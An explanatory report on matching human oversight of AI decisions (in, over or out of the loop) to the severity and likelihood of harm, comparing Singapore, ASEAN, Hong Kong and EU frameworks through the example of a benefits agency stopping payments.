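# Matching human oversight of AI to the severity and likelihood of harm: in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop

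## The three levels of oversight and the severity-likelihood matrix

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check, approve or correct what the system does. Oversight takes staff time, so many organisations decide how much each decision needs by estimating how bad an error would be and how likely harm is. A person approves every decision when the risk is high, a supervisor monitors the system and can step in when the risk is moderate, and the system runs without anyone watching when the risk is low.

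The names for these levels come from control loops in engineering. With a human in the loop (HITL), no decision takes effect until a person makes or approves it. With a human over the loop (HOTL), which many writers call human-on-the-loop, the system acts by default while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop (HOOTL), the system decides and acts, and no person can intervene in individual decisions.

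Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), illustrates each level with an example in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). A doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final diagnosis (in the loop). A driver follows a satellite-navigation route but can change it mid-journey when a road is congested (over the loop). A shop's software suggests products to customers, and nobody reviews the suggestions (out of the loop).

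The same software can run at any of the three levels. For example, a benefits agency might use an AI system to review claimants' records and flag people whose payments should stop because they appear ineligible. If a caseworker must approve each decision before payments stop, a human is in the loop. If payments stop automatically after a notice period unless a supervisor cancels the decision, a human is over the loop. If payments stop immediately and the claimant can only complain afterwards, the human is out of the loop.

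### Severity, likelihood and the grid

Severity is how bad the harm is if the system errs, including how many people it affects and how long it lasts. If an agency wrongly cuts off a claimant's benefits, the claimant may miss a rent payment, and a faulty rule applied to the whole caseload repeats that harm for many claimants. Likelihood, which some frameworks call "probability", is the chance that the harm occurs. It differs from the system's error rate because an error that staff correct before the payment is due may harm nobody.

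A risk matrix is a grid that sorts risks into cells by severity and likelihood and gives each cell a rating. An oversight tier is the level of human involvement that a framework assigns to each rating. The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns.

| | Low likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | An accurate system occasionally stops the income of someone entitled to it | An inaccurate system often does so |
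| **Low severity** | An accurate shop recommender occasionally suggests an unwanted product | An inaccurate recommender often does so |

PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a one-page guide, orders the levels of oversight from out of the loop at low risk to in the loop at high risk. The matrix's top-right and bottom-left cells are easy to place on this scale, but the other two require a judgement about whether rare, severe harm ranks above frequent, minor harm. The word "risk" can also mislead, because in a matrix it combines severity with likelihood, whereas *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the chance of harm alone.

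Reversibility is whether anyone can undo a wrong decision, and how quickly and fully. The agency can pay a claimant the missing money, but it cannot easily give back a flat the claimant lost in the meantime. PDPC mentions reversibility in a footnote, as one of several further factors an organisation may weigh.

The rating also depends on whether the organisation does it before or after counting safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. A rating used to decide whether a human check is necessary has to leave that check out, or the reasoning becomes circular. For example, the benefits agency might rate its system as low-risk because a caseworker reviews every proposal, then conclude from the low rating that it could do without the caseworker. Mastercard, one of the companies that PDPC describes, scores a proposed AI project on factors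 such as its data sources and its impact on individuals, and looks for ways to reduce the risk as part of the same process. Its initial score is close to a measure of inherent risk.

### Gates and switches

"In the loop" is an imprecise metaphor, and some researchers would drop it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that a remotely operated machine has a real loop, in which information travels from its sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to its motors, so a person can be part of it. A decision about a benefit claim has no such return path. In ordinary speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. An official who receives a copy of every decision is in the loop in that sense but may have no power to stop any of them. The paper uses "humanwashing" to mean using such language to present a system in the best light without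 disclosing its possible downsides.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute keep the labels but replace the image with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no decision, the person is a gate, with a "constitutive" role, and the arrangement is HITL. If the process runs anyway but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the result, the person is a switch, with a "corrective" role, and the arrangement is HOTL. Suppose the caseworker at the benefits agency is off sick. If the claimants the system flagged keep their money until the caseworker returns, the caseworker is a gate. If they lose it on schedule, the caseworker is at most a switch.

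A routine sign-off counts as a gate under this test. Suppose the caseworker approves every proposal within seconds and never opens a file. No payment would stop without the click, so the click is still a necessary link in the chain, and Baum and Laux classify any mandatory endorsement as HITL, "however routine". By contrast, when the supervisor watches the queue and lets a stop go through, that stop would have gone through with nobody watching. Baum and Laux do not regard such watching as useless, since an attentive supervisor would have prevented a bad decision. But the labels describe only the person's place in the chain, not whether the person is paying attention.

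Chiodo and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, asking whether the person can affect the content of the result or can only halt the process. If a route planner shows one route for the driver to accept or refuse, they call this "trivial monitoring" and group it with human-on-the-loop. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an "endpoint action". If it asks a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, the exchange is an "involved interaction". On this view a caseworker with only an approve button and a reject button is closer to a supervisor, while on Baum and Laux's view the same caseworker is a gate. Chiodo and colleagues' distinction is useful for judging how much a person can contribute, but the causal test seems better for sorting oversight into tiers, because the tiers differ in what happens to the claimant when nobody acts.

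The level of oversight can also vary between decisions within one system. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, over the loop for routing, and out of the loop for emergency braking. PDPC's satellite-navigation example is similarly mixed, because the driver first picks one of several routes and can alter it only later. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who must approve any decision to stop payments may have no part in deciding which claimants the system flags.

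### When the supervisor can act

Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of supervision by when the supervisor can act. In synchronous supervision, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene immediately, like an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. In asynchronous supervision, a person reviews the system's work periodically, for instance through daily logs or weekly audits, and any correction applies to future decisions. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits before the system operates and revises them based on how it behaves, as the driver does when adjusting the sensitivity of the emergency brakes.

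Review is synchronous if the supervisor can act before a decision takes effect, however long the delay, and asynchronous if the supervisor sees the decision only afterwards. If the benefits agency holds all proposed stops until Friday and a supervisor looks through the batch before it goes out, the review is synchronous, because the supervisor can act before any claimant loses money. (If the batch cannot go out without the supervisor's release, the supervisor is a gate.) If the stops take effect daily and the supervisor reads about them on Friday, the review is asynchronous. It may improve the system later, but it comes too late to prevent that week's mistakes.

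Baum and Laux count all three forms as human-on-the-loop. The difference between them is large for a claimant, so it is safer to use HOTL from here on to mean only synchronous supervision. If staff can only audit a decision later, or influenced it only by setting rules in advance, it counts as HOOTL because nobody can intervene in that individual decision. People can still have a good deal of control over such a system through rules and audits.

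### Where the vocabulary came from

People were grading human involvement in automation long before current AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles, manipulators and sensors from a distance, and proposed ten levels from full human control to full automation. The wording most people cite comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below condenses that wording and adds the person's causal position.

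| Level | What the computer does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Decides and acts alone |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Gate |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Gate |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Switch |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or at its own discretion | Learns afterwards, if at all |
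| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6, one of nine steps on the scale, is a change of kind, because the system no longer needs a person's approval to act and instead acts unless a person objects. In the benefits agency, a caseworker at level 5 gets a form that must be signed before the payment stops. At level 6, the caseworker gets a message that the payment will stop unless someone objects. A busy caseworker might treat the two in much the same way, but if both are ignored, the claimant keeps the money at level 5 and loses it at level 6.

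Parasuraman and colleagues also split automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) summarises their approach as a trade-off between human performance, the reliability of the automation and the cost of the consequences. Reliability and cost are early versions of likelihood and severity. The two-by-two matrix has no axis for human performance, meaning how well a person would do the job that the design leaves to them.

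Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the scale for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single line from human to computer implies that more automation always means less human control. A surgical robot, however, automates a great deal and still lets the surgeon make more precise incisions. Shneiderman therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends that designers aim for high levels of both in complex, poorly understood tasks. He reports that even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

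People debating autonomous weapons used the three loop labels before AI governance adopted them. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so without human input. *Losing Humanity* also warns that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited. This concern applies well beyond weapons. Official language could also blur the levels. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's 2012 directive used "autonomous weapon system" for both unsupervised weapons and those under human supervision.

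Singapore combined the labels and the harm matrix for businesses in January 2019, in the first edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). "Over the loop" then meant only that people could adjust a system's parameters while it ran. A year later PDPC added that the person has a supervisory role and can take over when something unexpected happens. Suade Labs, a regulatory-software company that PDPC uses as an illustration, still uses "human-over-the-loop" in the older sense, for tuning its model according to whether a customer prefers false alarms or missed cases. This looks like what Baum and Laux call anticipatory supervision.

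Sources use these terms differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts a spam filter or an automated credit decision as on the loop if people can override the result afterwards. This report counts those systems as out of the loop because the decision has already taken effect. The meaning of "human-in-command" is even less settled. Chiodo and colleagues use it for people with overall authority, who determine a system's high-level functioning, while some risk frameworks use it for a middle tier of supervision. In this report it means overall authority unless the text says otherwise.

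### What the person contributes

Having a person approve a system's outputs prevents harm only if that person notices errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the human overseer catches and corrects. The override rate is the share of its outputs that the overseer changes, whether rightly or wrongly. A caseworker who rejected the system's proposals at random would have a substantial override rate but would still let many wrongful stops through. A very low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that the caseworker has stopped reading its proposals.

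It also matters whether the person can form an independent view. Baum and Laux separate cases where someone could in principle reach the same judgement by other means, such as a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the rest of the case, from cases where the judgement depends on how the system represents the world. They give the example of an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow the alarm system's predictions. That doctor can still override an alarm, but is less able to see what the system has missed. A caseworker who reads the claimant's file is closer to the judge's position, and has more to check the AI against than one who reads only the AI's summary.

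Substantive review is usually called meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Baum and Laux set a similar standard for an overseer, who must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks. They conclude that a supervisor who meets this standard may protect people better than someone who approves every decision without judgement. The tiers reserve the gate for the most dangerous decisions on the assumption that it is the stronger safeguard, which this conclusion calls into question. A gate does guarantee that no decision takes effect while the caseworker is away, but when the caseworker is present, the protection depends on how carefully they review each case.

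## What the published matrices tell organisations to do

Organisations can match oversight to risk by following voluntary frameworks from public bodies in Singapore, Southeast Asia and Hong Kong, which weigh the severity and likelihood of harm, or a variant that two researchers proposed in 2025. All four accept light human control, or none, for the least dangerous systems. Three call for close control of the most dangerous, but Singapore's grid does not specify a level for those. The four differ on how much control to require when harm is severe but rare, which is probably the case for any benefits system accurate enough for an agency to buy. They also differ on whether cost or speed can excuse an organisation from having a person approve each decision.

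### Singapore's unassigned cells

Under the second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, an organisation first identifies its commercial aim, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs it against the risks. It then places the decision on a two-by-two grid showing the severity and probability of harm to the person or organisation that the decision is about. PDPC leaves each organisation to define harm and assess its severity and probability, because a hospital's concerns about a wrong diagnosis differ from a clothing shop's concerns about recommending the wrong shirt.

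The four cells in PDPC's matrix are labelled only by severity and probability, such as "High severity, low probability", and PDPC does not assign a level of oversight to any of them. A benefits agency can therefore use the matrix to classify its risk, but not to determine whether caseworkers must approve each stopped payment.

The only worked example concerns an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. PDPC defines the harm as a suggestion that does not meet the customer's needs. It rates the severity as low because customers still choose what to buy, and leaves the probability open because that depends on how well the system works. It concludes from the low severity alone that the recommendations need no human intervention. The example therefore covers the bottom row of the grid, where low severity means out of the loop whatever the likelihood. The top row, where decisions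 about benefits belong, has no example. PDPC describes the case as a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder ones.

A rating can also change while the software stays the same. In another version of the same example, IMDA, the Singapore agency that acts as PDPC, describes a recommender that keeps promoting sugary drinks to one group of customers. If public concern about diabetes then grows, the shop may have to reconsider how much harm it is doing. IMDA suggests adjusting the model to promote fewer sugary drinks, which reduces the harm without adding a reviewer.

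Two companies that PDPC presents as illustrations reached their decisions in other ways. Grab, a ride-hailing company, allocates over 5,000 trips a minute. It keeps people out of the loop because they could not review so many allocations and because a poor one does little or no harm to life. Suade Labs, the regulatory-software company, has people make the final decisions because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and a mistake could leave a customer with a large bill for breaking the rules. Suade's reasons include the severity of a mistake but not how often the software makes one.

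In a footnote, PDPC adds other considerations to severity and probability: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person can obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible or meaningful for a human to take part. It does not explain how to weigh these factors, and an organisation could use some of them to argue either way. The benefits agency could call wrongly stopping someone's benefits reversible if it counted only the money, or irreversible if it also counted the lost flat.

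The 2020 edition appears to be the latest. In January 2026, Singapore launched a separate framework for AI agents that builds on the 2020 text, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### ASEAN and the meaning of "and/or"

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, or ASEAN, reused Singapore's grid in its 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* and added three risk ratings:

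- **Minimal risk** covers systems with low severity and low probability of harm, which may run with minimal human intervention.
- **Medium risk** calls for either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry.
- **High risk** covers systems with "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm". People should control these closely enough that the systems cannot make dangerous decisions independently.

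Taken literally, "and/or" makes three of the four cells high-risk and the fourth minimal, which leaves no cell for medium risk. A shop recommender would be high-risk just because it often suggests unwanted products. ASEAN is very unlikely to have meant this, since its own example of a system that needs nobody in the loop is a recommendation algorithm.

ASEAN then applies a narrower test to choose the level of oversight. It recommends a human in the loop, "in general", for systems that have high severity *and* high probability of harm. A system that rarely errs but does great damage when it does is high-risk on the first test but doesn't meet the second. The guide clearly calls for close human control of such a system, but leaves unclear whether someone has to approve each decision or whether a supervisor would be enough. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI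 Governance and Ethics* summarises the guide as recommending a human in the loop for high-risk systems in general. That reading is safer for claimants, but it goes further than ASEAN's wording.

ASEAN gives organisations more help than PDPC does in working out the rating. It asks how many people the system could affect and lists livelihoods, privacy and market integrity among the things to consider. It expects a hospital to have a lower threshold for calling harm severe than an online shop, and it encourages special consideration for vulnerable people, who would include many benefit claimants. Reversibility appears first as part of the calculation of severity or probability and again as a further factor, so an organisation that followed the guide exactly would count it twice.

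ASEAN also warns that a system's high accuracy can cause automation bias, or "rubber stamping risk", in the people who approve its output. The fewer mistakes a system makes, the more correct proposals a reviewer approves between mistakes. Approval may therefore be least reliable when harm is severe but rare, the same cell in which the guide leaves it unclear whether approval is needed.

In a companion guide on generative AI, ASEAN (2025) makes policy recommendations on subjects such as accountability, incident reporting and testing. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes this guide as a supplement to the 2024 one, so the three ratings seem to remain in place.

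### Hong Kong's single scale and its exception for cost

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, is for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data. An organisation places its system on a single scale from lower to higher risk, rather than in a grid, after considering the probability, severity and duration of the system's impact and the amount, sensitivity, quality and security of the data.

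High-risk systems should have a human in the loop, and those with minimal or low risk may run without one. PCPD's middle option is "human-in-command", which means a person is over the loop, overseeing the system and intervening whenever necessary.

PCPD addresses benefits more directly than Singapore or ASEAN. Its list of uses that may carry higher risk includes assessing eligibility for social welfare, screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. It generally treats a system as high-risk if the output may significantly affect someone's legal rights or access to services, a test an agency could apply without estimating an error rate. PCPD also describes a system with a "high likelihood of causing severe and long-lasting harms" as an example of high risk, but does not set this as the minimum standard. An accurate benefits system would therefore probably still count as high-risk.

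The exception is broad, however. Organisations may consider supervision instead if having a human in the loop "is not cost-effective or practicable". Since PCPD asks for a human in the loop only when the risk is high, the exception seems to apply to exactly those systems. If the benefits system flagged 1,000 claimants a week and a proper review took half an hour, the agency would need 500 hours of caseworkers' time a week, or about 14 full-time staff. If it decided that this was not cost-effective, it could let payments stop by default under a supervisor, although the harm to claimants would be as severe and as likely as before. PCPD sets no threshold for what is too expensive, but it considers the remaining risk acceptable only if the organisation has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable and the benefits significantly outweigh it. This somewhat limits how freely an agency could use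 the exception.

The rating is also partly circular, because it helps set the level of human oversight but also depends on it. PCPD tells organisations to consider how well their safeguards reduce the risk, and human oversight is one of the safeguards it refers them to. It also says that a system that decides alone may be riskier than one that makes recommendations to a person. An agency can avoid the circularity by rating inherent risk, the risk before its caseworkers' checks are taken into account.

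In August, PCPD (2026) issued a supplement on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The supplement keeps the 2024 framework generally in force and adds the reversibility of an operation to the factors organisations should weigh. It also recommends a human in the loop for high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions, such as permanently deleting personal data, and makes no exception for cost.

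A government department in Hong Kong has other official guidance to consider. The Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the government originally developed for its own departments, bases the degree of human intervention on the severity of the ethical issues. Likelihood is not part of that principle, so a low error rate would not reduce the oversight that a benefits system needs. For generative AI, a Digital Policy Office presentation (2026) shows four tiers. The top tier is prohibited, high risk requires a human in the loop, and the bottom tier requires self-certification.

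### Influence as an axis

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) replaces the likelihood axis with the system's influence, meaning how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence. The paper draws on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for judging the credibility of computer models of medical devices, and on 2025 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about AI in decisions on drugs. The underlying idea is that a system's risk depends on how it is used to answer a particular question. For example, when a model is wrong about a drug, clinical studies may expose the mistake, but regulators who have only the model will repeat it.

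The other axis is the consequence of a wrong decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić adapt this grid from ASME's:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

Likelihood is still included, but as part of "consequence", which combines the severity of harm, its probability and the chance of detecting an error before it does damage. Detectability is a useful addition, because an error that staff would easily spot is less dangerous than one that looks like a correct answer. But the paper's three worked cases include no estimate of the error rate or of how often staff would catch a mistake. Their consequence ratings are based mainly on how bad a mistake would be.

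The researchers themselves propose how to match this grid to levels of oversight. They assign human-in-command to high risk, human-in-the-loop to medium and medium-high risk, and human-on-the-loop to low and medium risk. Because medium risk falls under both of the last two, an organisation in any of the three medium cells has to choose between having a person approve the AI's decisions and having a person supervise it. No cell is assigned a human out of the loop, so even the online shop would need someone to watch its recommendations.

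"Human-in-command" is the top level of this scale but the middle level of Hong Kong's, and its duties differ between the two. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of bank loans, a loan officer reviews the system's recommendations and makes the final decision. The officer also controls when the bank uses the system and can suspend it on finding systematic bias. In Hong Kong's version, the person lets the system run and steps in when necessary. A bank that used the paper's risk ratings with Hong Kong's definition of human-in-command would remove the approval step from its most dangerous decisions.

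The paper is less clear about where loans belong. It earlier gives credit approval as a typical use for a human in the loop, but its worked case rates credit approval as high-risk and puts a human in command. A person approves the decision either way, so the applicant would hardly notice the difference.

Influence can also be hard to rate. In one worked case, a system books patients' appointments automatically. Its output determines the booking, which suggests high influence, but Kandikatla and Radeljić rate its influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions. That is a reason to rate consequence as low rather than to lower the influence rating. Rating influence as high would move the system from low-medium to medium risk, where a human in the loop becomes an option.

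In the benefits agency, the system's influence would be moderate if caseworkers read each claimant's file and sometimes disagreed with the system, but high if they approved whatever it proposed, regardless of what the procedure manual requires. This makes influence a more realistic measure than whether a reviewer is present, but the agency would have to know how its reviewers behave before it could use the rating to decide what kind of reviewer it needs.

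### The benefits agency under all four schemes

Suppose the agency's system is usually right about who is ineligible, but a claimant whose payments are wrongly stopped can lose their home. The harm is high in severity and low in likelihood.

| Scheme | Rating | Oversight before a payment stops |
|---|---|---|
| PDPC (Singapore) | High severity, low probability | Not specified |
| ASEAN | High risk | Close human control, with no clear requirement that someone approve each decision |
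| PCPD (Hong Kong) | High risk | A caseworker approves each stop, or a supervisor can intervene if approval is not cost-effective or practicable |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | High if the system's output settles the matter, medium-high if the caseworker gives other evidence real weight | A caseworker approves each stop, and at high risk people also have authority to suspend the system |

For a decision this serious, the likelihood of harm has little effect on the oversight these schemes prescribe. If the system is often wrong, the agency moves to another cell in Singapore's scheme with no oversight level attached. Its position in Hong Kong probably stays the same, because welfare eligibility was already a high-risk use. The result on the 2025 grid does not change either, because the consequence rating was already at its maximum. Only ASEAN's guidance becomes firmer, because the system now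 meets the narrower test for a human in the loop.

The matrices disagree in a different way about trivial decisions. If the agency also uses AI to choose what time of day to send text-message reminders, a mistake is a minor nuisance. Singapore's example and Hong Kong's scale would allow the system to run unattended, as would ASEAN's guide if mistakes were rare. On the 2025 grid, high influence and low consequence make it a medium risk, so the agency would need at least a supervisor and possibly someone to approve the timing of each message.

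These results partly reflect what each scheme counts:

| Criterion | PDPC | ASEAN | PCPD | Kandikatla and Radeljić |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Axis | Axis | Part of the rating | Part of consequence |
| Likelihood | Axis | Axis | Part of the rating | Part of consequence |
| Reversibility | Extra factor | Part of the rating and extra factor | Duration in 2024, reversibility added for agents in 2026 | Not a separate criterion |
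| Weight of the AI's output in the decision | Not in the grid | A point for reviewers to consider | Degree of autonomy | Axis |
| Chance of catching an error first | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Part of consequence |
| Feasibility or cost of human review | Feasibility | Feasibility | Both | No exception |

None of the four frameworks has a points system like the one used to set Canada's impact levels for government decisions. Each agency has to decide for itself where "high" begins, so two agencies could carefully apply the same framework to the same software and still rate it differently.

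### Decisions too fast to approve

Some systems act too quickly for a person to approve their actions first. PDPC considers a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, and ASEAN repeats both examples almost word for word. Kandikatla and Radeljić disagree about vehicles. They accept that a car can automate everyday navigation, but want either a human in the loop to confirm safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance, or strict human-in-command authority over them.

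Singapore and ASEAN have the stronger argument, at least for emergency braking. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car would travel about 14 metres while the driver took one second to confirm the braking. If the driver did not respond, the car would not brake. Kandikatla and Radeljić recognise that human review can cause harmful delay, and give emergency medicine as an example. But their rule increases oversight with risk, so it requires the most human involvement in some of the situations where waiting for a person does the most harm.

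Reserving approval for high-risk decisions assumes that a person's approval makes a dangerous decision safer. The braking example also shows that this depends on what happens during the wait for approval. Requiring a caseworker's approval protects a claimant because payments continue while the caseworker is away. But a car keeps moving while its driver hesitates, so requiring the driver's approval endangers the people it is supposed to protect. None of the four schemes has a separate criterion for the effect of waiting, although an organisation could consider it under feasibility.

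An organisation that cannot use a gate needs another form of control. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take over, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, and that the system shut down safely where human control is impossible. ASEAN's example of supervision is a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road while the car drives itself. The driver may correct a gradual drift out of lane. Emergency braking happens too quickly for the driver to intervene, so the important human decisions come earlier, when engineers choose how sensitive the brakes should be and test them.

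High-speed trading has the same problem with less physical danger. PDPC suggests that algorithmic trading may carry more risk than product recommendations, but accepts that nobody can approve each trade. A supervisor who sees heavy losses can halt the program, but the earlier trades have already gone through. People were out of the loop for those trades, and the only protection was whatever limits the firm had set in advance.

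Someone approving trades one at a time would also miss a harm that both Singapore and ASEAN describe. If many investors follow the same stock-recommendation algorithm, they may all buy or sell together and make the market more volatile. Each recommendation could look sensible to the person reviewing it, and only someone watching the whole market would see the danger.

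## Laws and guidance on human involvement in decisions about people

With a risk matrix, each organisation judges for itself how severe and how likely a harm is. In the EU and UK, legislators have mostly made that judgement already, by listing the uses of AI they consider dangerous or describing the kinds of decision that matter most to people. An organisation's duties depend on the category its system falls into. In the EU, for example, a benefits agency cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by showing that its software is rarely wrong.

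These categories usually determine whether a person must oversee the system, but seldom whether that person must approve each decision or only be able to intervene. Regulators have been more specific about how to tell whether the person has any real effect on the result. The UK's privacy regulator found that employers often misjudged this in their own hiring.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

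The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The others are for specific uses, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. This clearly includes a system for stopping payments to ineligible claimants.

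In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a listed use covers it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't change the classification. Under the AI Act, the duty of human oversight follows from the classification, which avoids the circularity in Hong Kong's framework.

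A supplier can still exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, preparing material for a later assessment, or improving work that a person has already completed. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating things like someone's finances or behaviour using personal data. Software that searches claimants' records for signs of ineligibility would probably count as profiling.

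The European Commission's *Essential Services* page applies these rules to tools that a benefits office might use:

| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a caseworker whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags an application for a caseworker to investigate for fraud | High-risk |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular applicant | High-risk |
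| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the caseworker must also review | Exempt |
| Translates an application | Exempt |
| Suggests which official should assess an application | Not on the list |

The fraud flag is high-risk even though a caseworker investigates every flagged claim, because the flag alone can lead to delay or suspension. The exemption for summaries looks less secure because it depends on caseworkers reviewing the relevant information in the medical reports themselves. If they have too many files and start relying on the summary, the tool will influence decisions far more than the exemption allows for, even though the software and its official purpose are the same.

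The European Commission would assess connected modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so an agency could not avoid the high-risk category by splitting its system into parts that look harmless. It would treat AI agents that work through linked actions the same way. The classifications may still change, since the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page presents them as drafts, open for comment until 23 July 2026.

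### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this work must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
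- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

A caseworker who approves every stopped payment could do all of these things, and so could a supervisor who watches the queue and can cancel a stop during the notice period. Article 14 therefore generally allows either arrangement. It also requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, so although the list determines whether the agency needs oversight, someone still has to assess the risk to decide how much.

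The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is stricter than any of the published matrices requires. However, if EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match could deprive someone of their liberty.

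Article 14's requirements are mostly about what the overseer can do. A caseworker can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation. A minimum rate for detecting errors would expose this problem, but Article 14 doesn't set one. It requires effective oversight without specifying how an agency should demonstrate it.

The European Union's high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits system running today could therefore continue unchanged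 for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

### When a score becomes a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts some automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or otherwise significantly affects the person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract.

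In the matrix, this rule concerns severity. Stopping someone's benefits has a legal effect whether the system errs once in ten cases or once in ten thousand, so a low error rate does not lift the ban. But the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person contributes nothing.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in the SCHUFA judgment, *Case C-634/21* (2023), that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the scores to lenders. If only the bank's refusal of a loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA's automated scoring would fall outside Article 22. The Court relied on the finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article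 22 GDPR*, that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The Court was worried about circumvention. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's protection. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that individuals therefore do not have to invoke it.

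This test resembles Kandikatla and Radeljić's influence axis, since it depends on how much weight the output carries in practice. Suppose a contractor supplies the benefits agency with fraud scores, and caseworkers stop the payments of nearly everyone who scores badly. The contractor may be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signs each letter. Showing that the scores are usually right would not help the contractor, because the test concerns how much the caseworkers rely on them.

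The ruling's implications are less clear for an agency that calculates its own scores, because the Court was considering a case with three parties. The Court also gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong, so an agency whose caseworkers reject one score in ten would have to argue from the circumstances.

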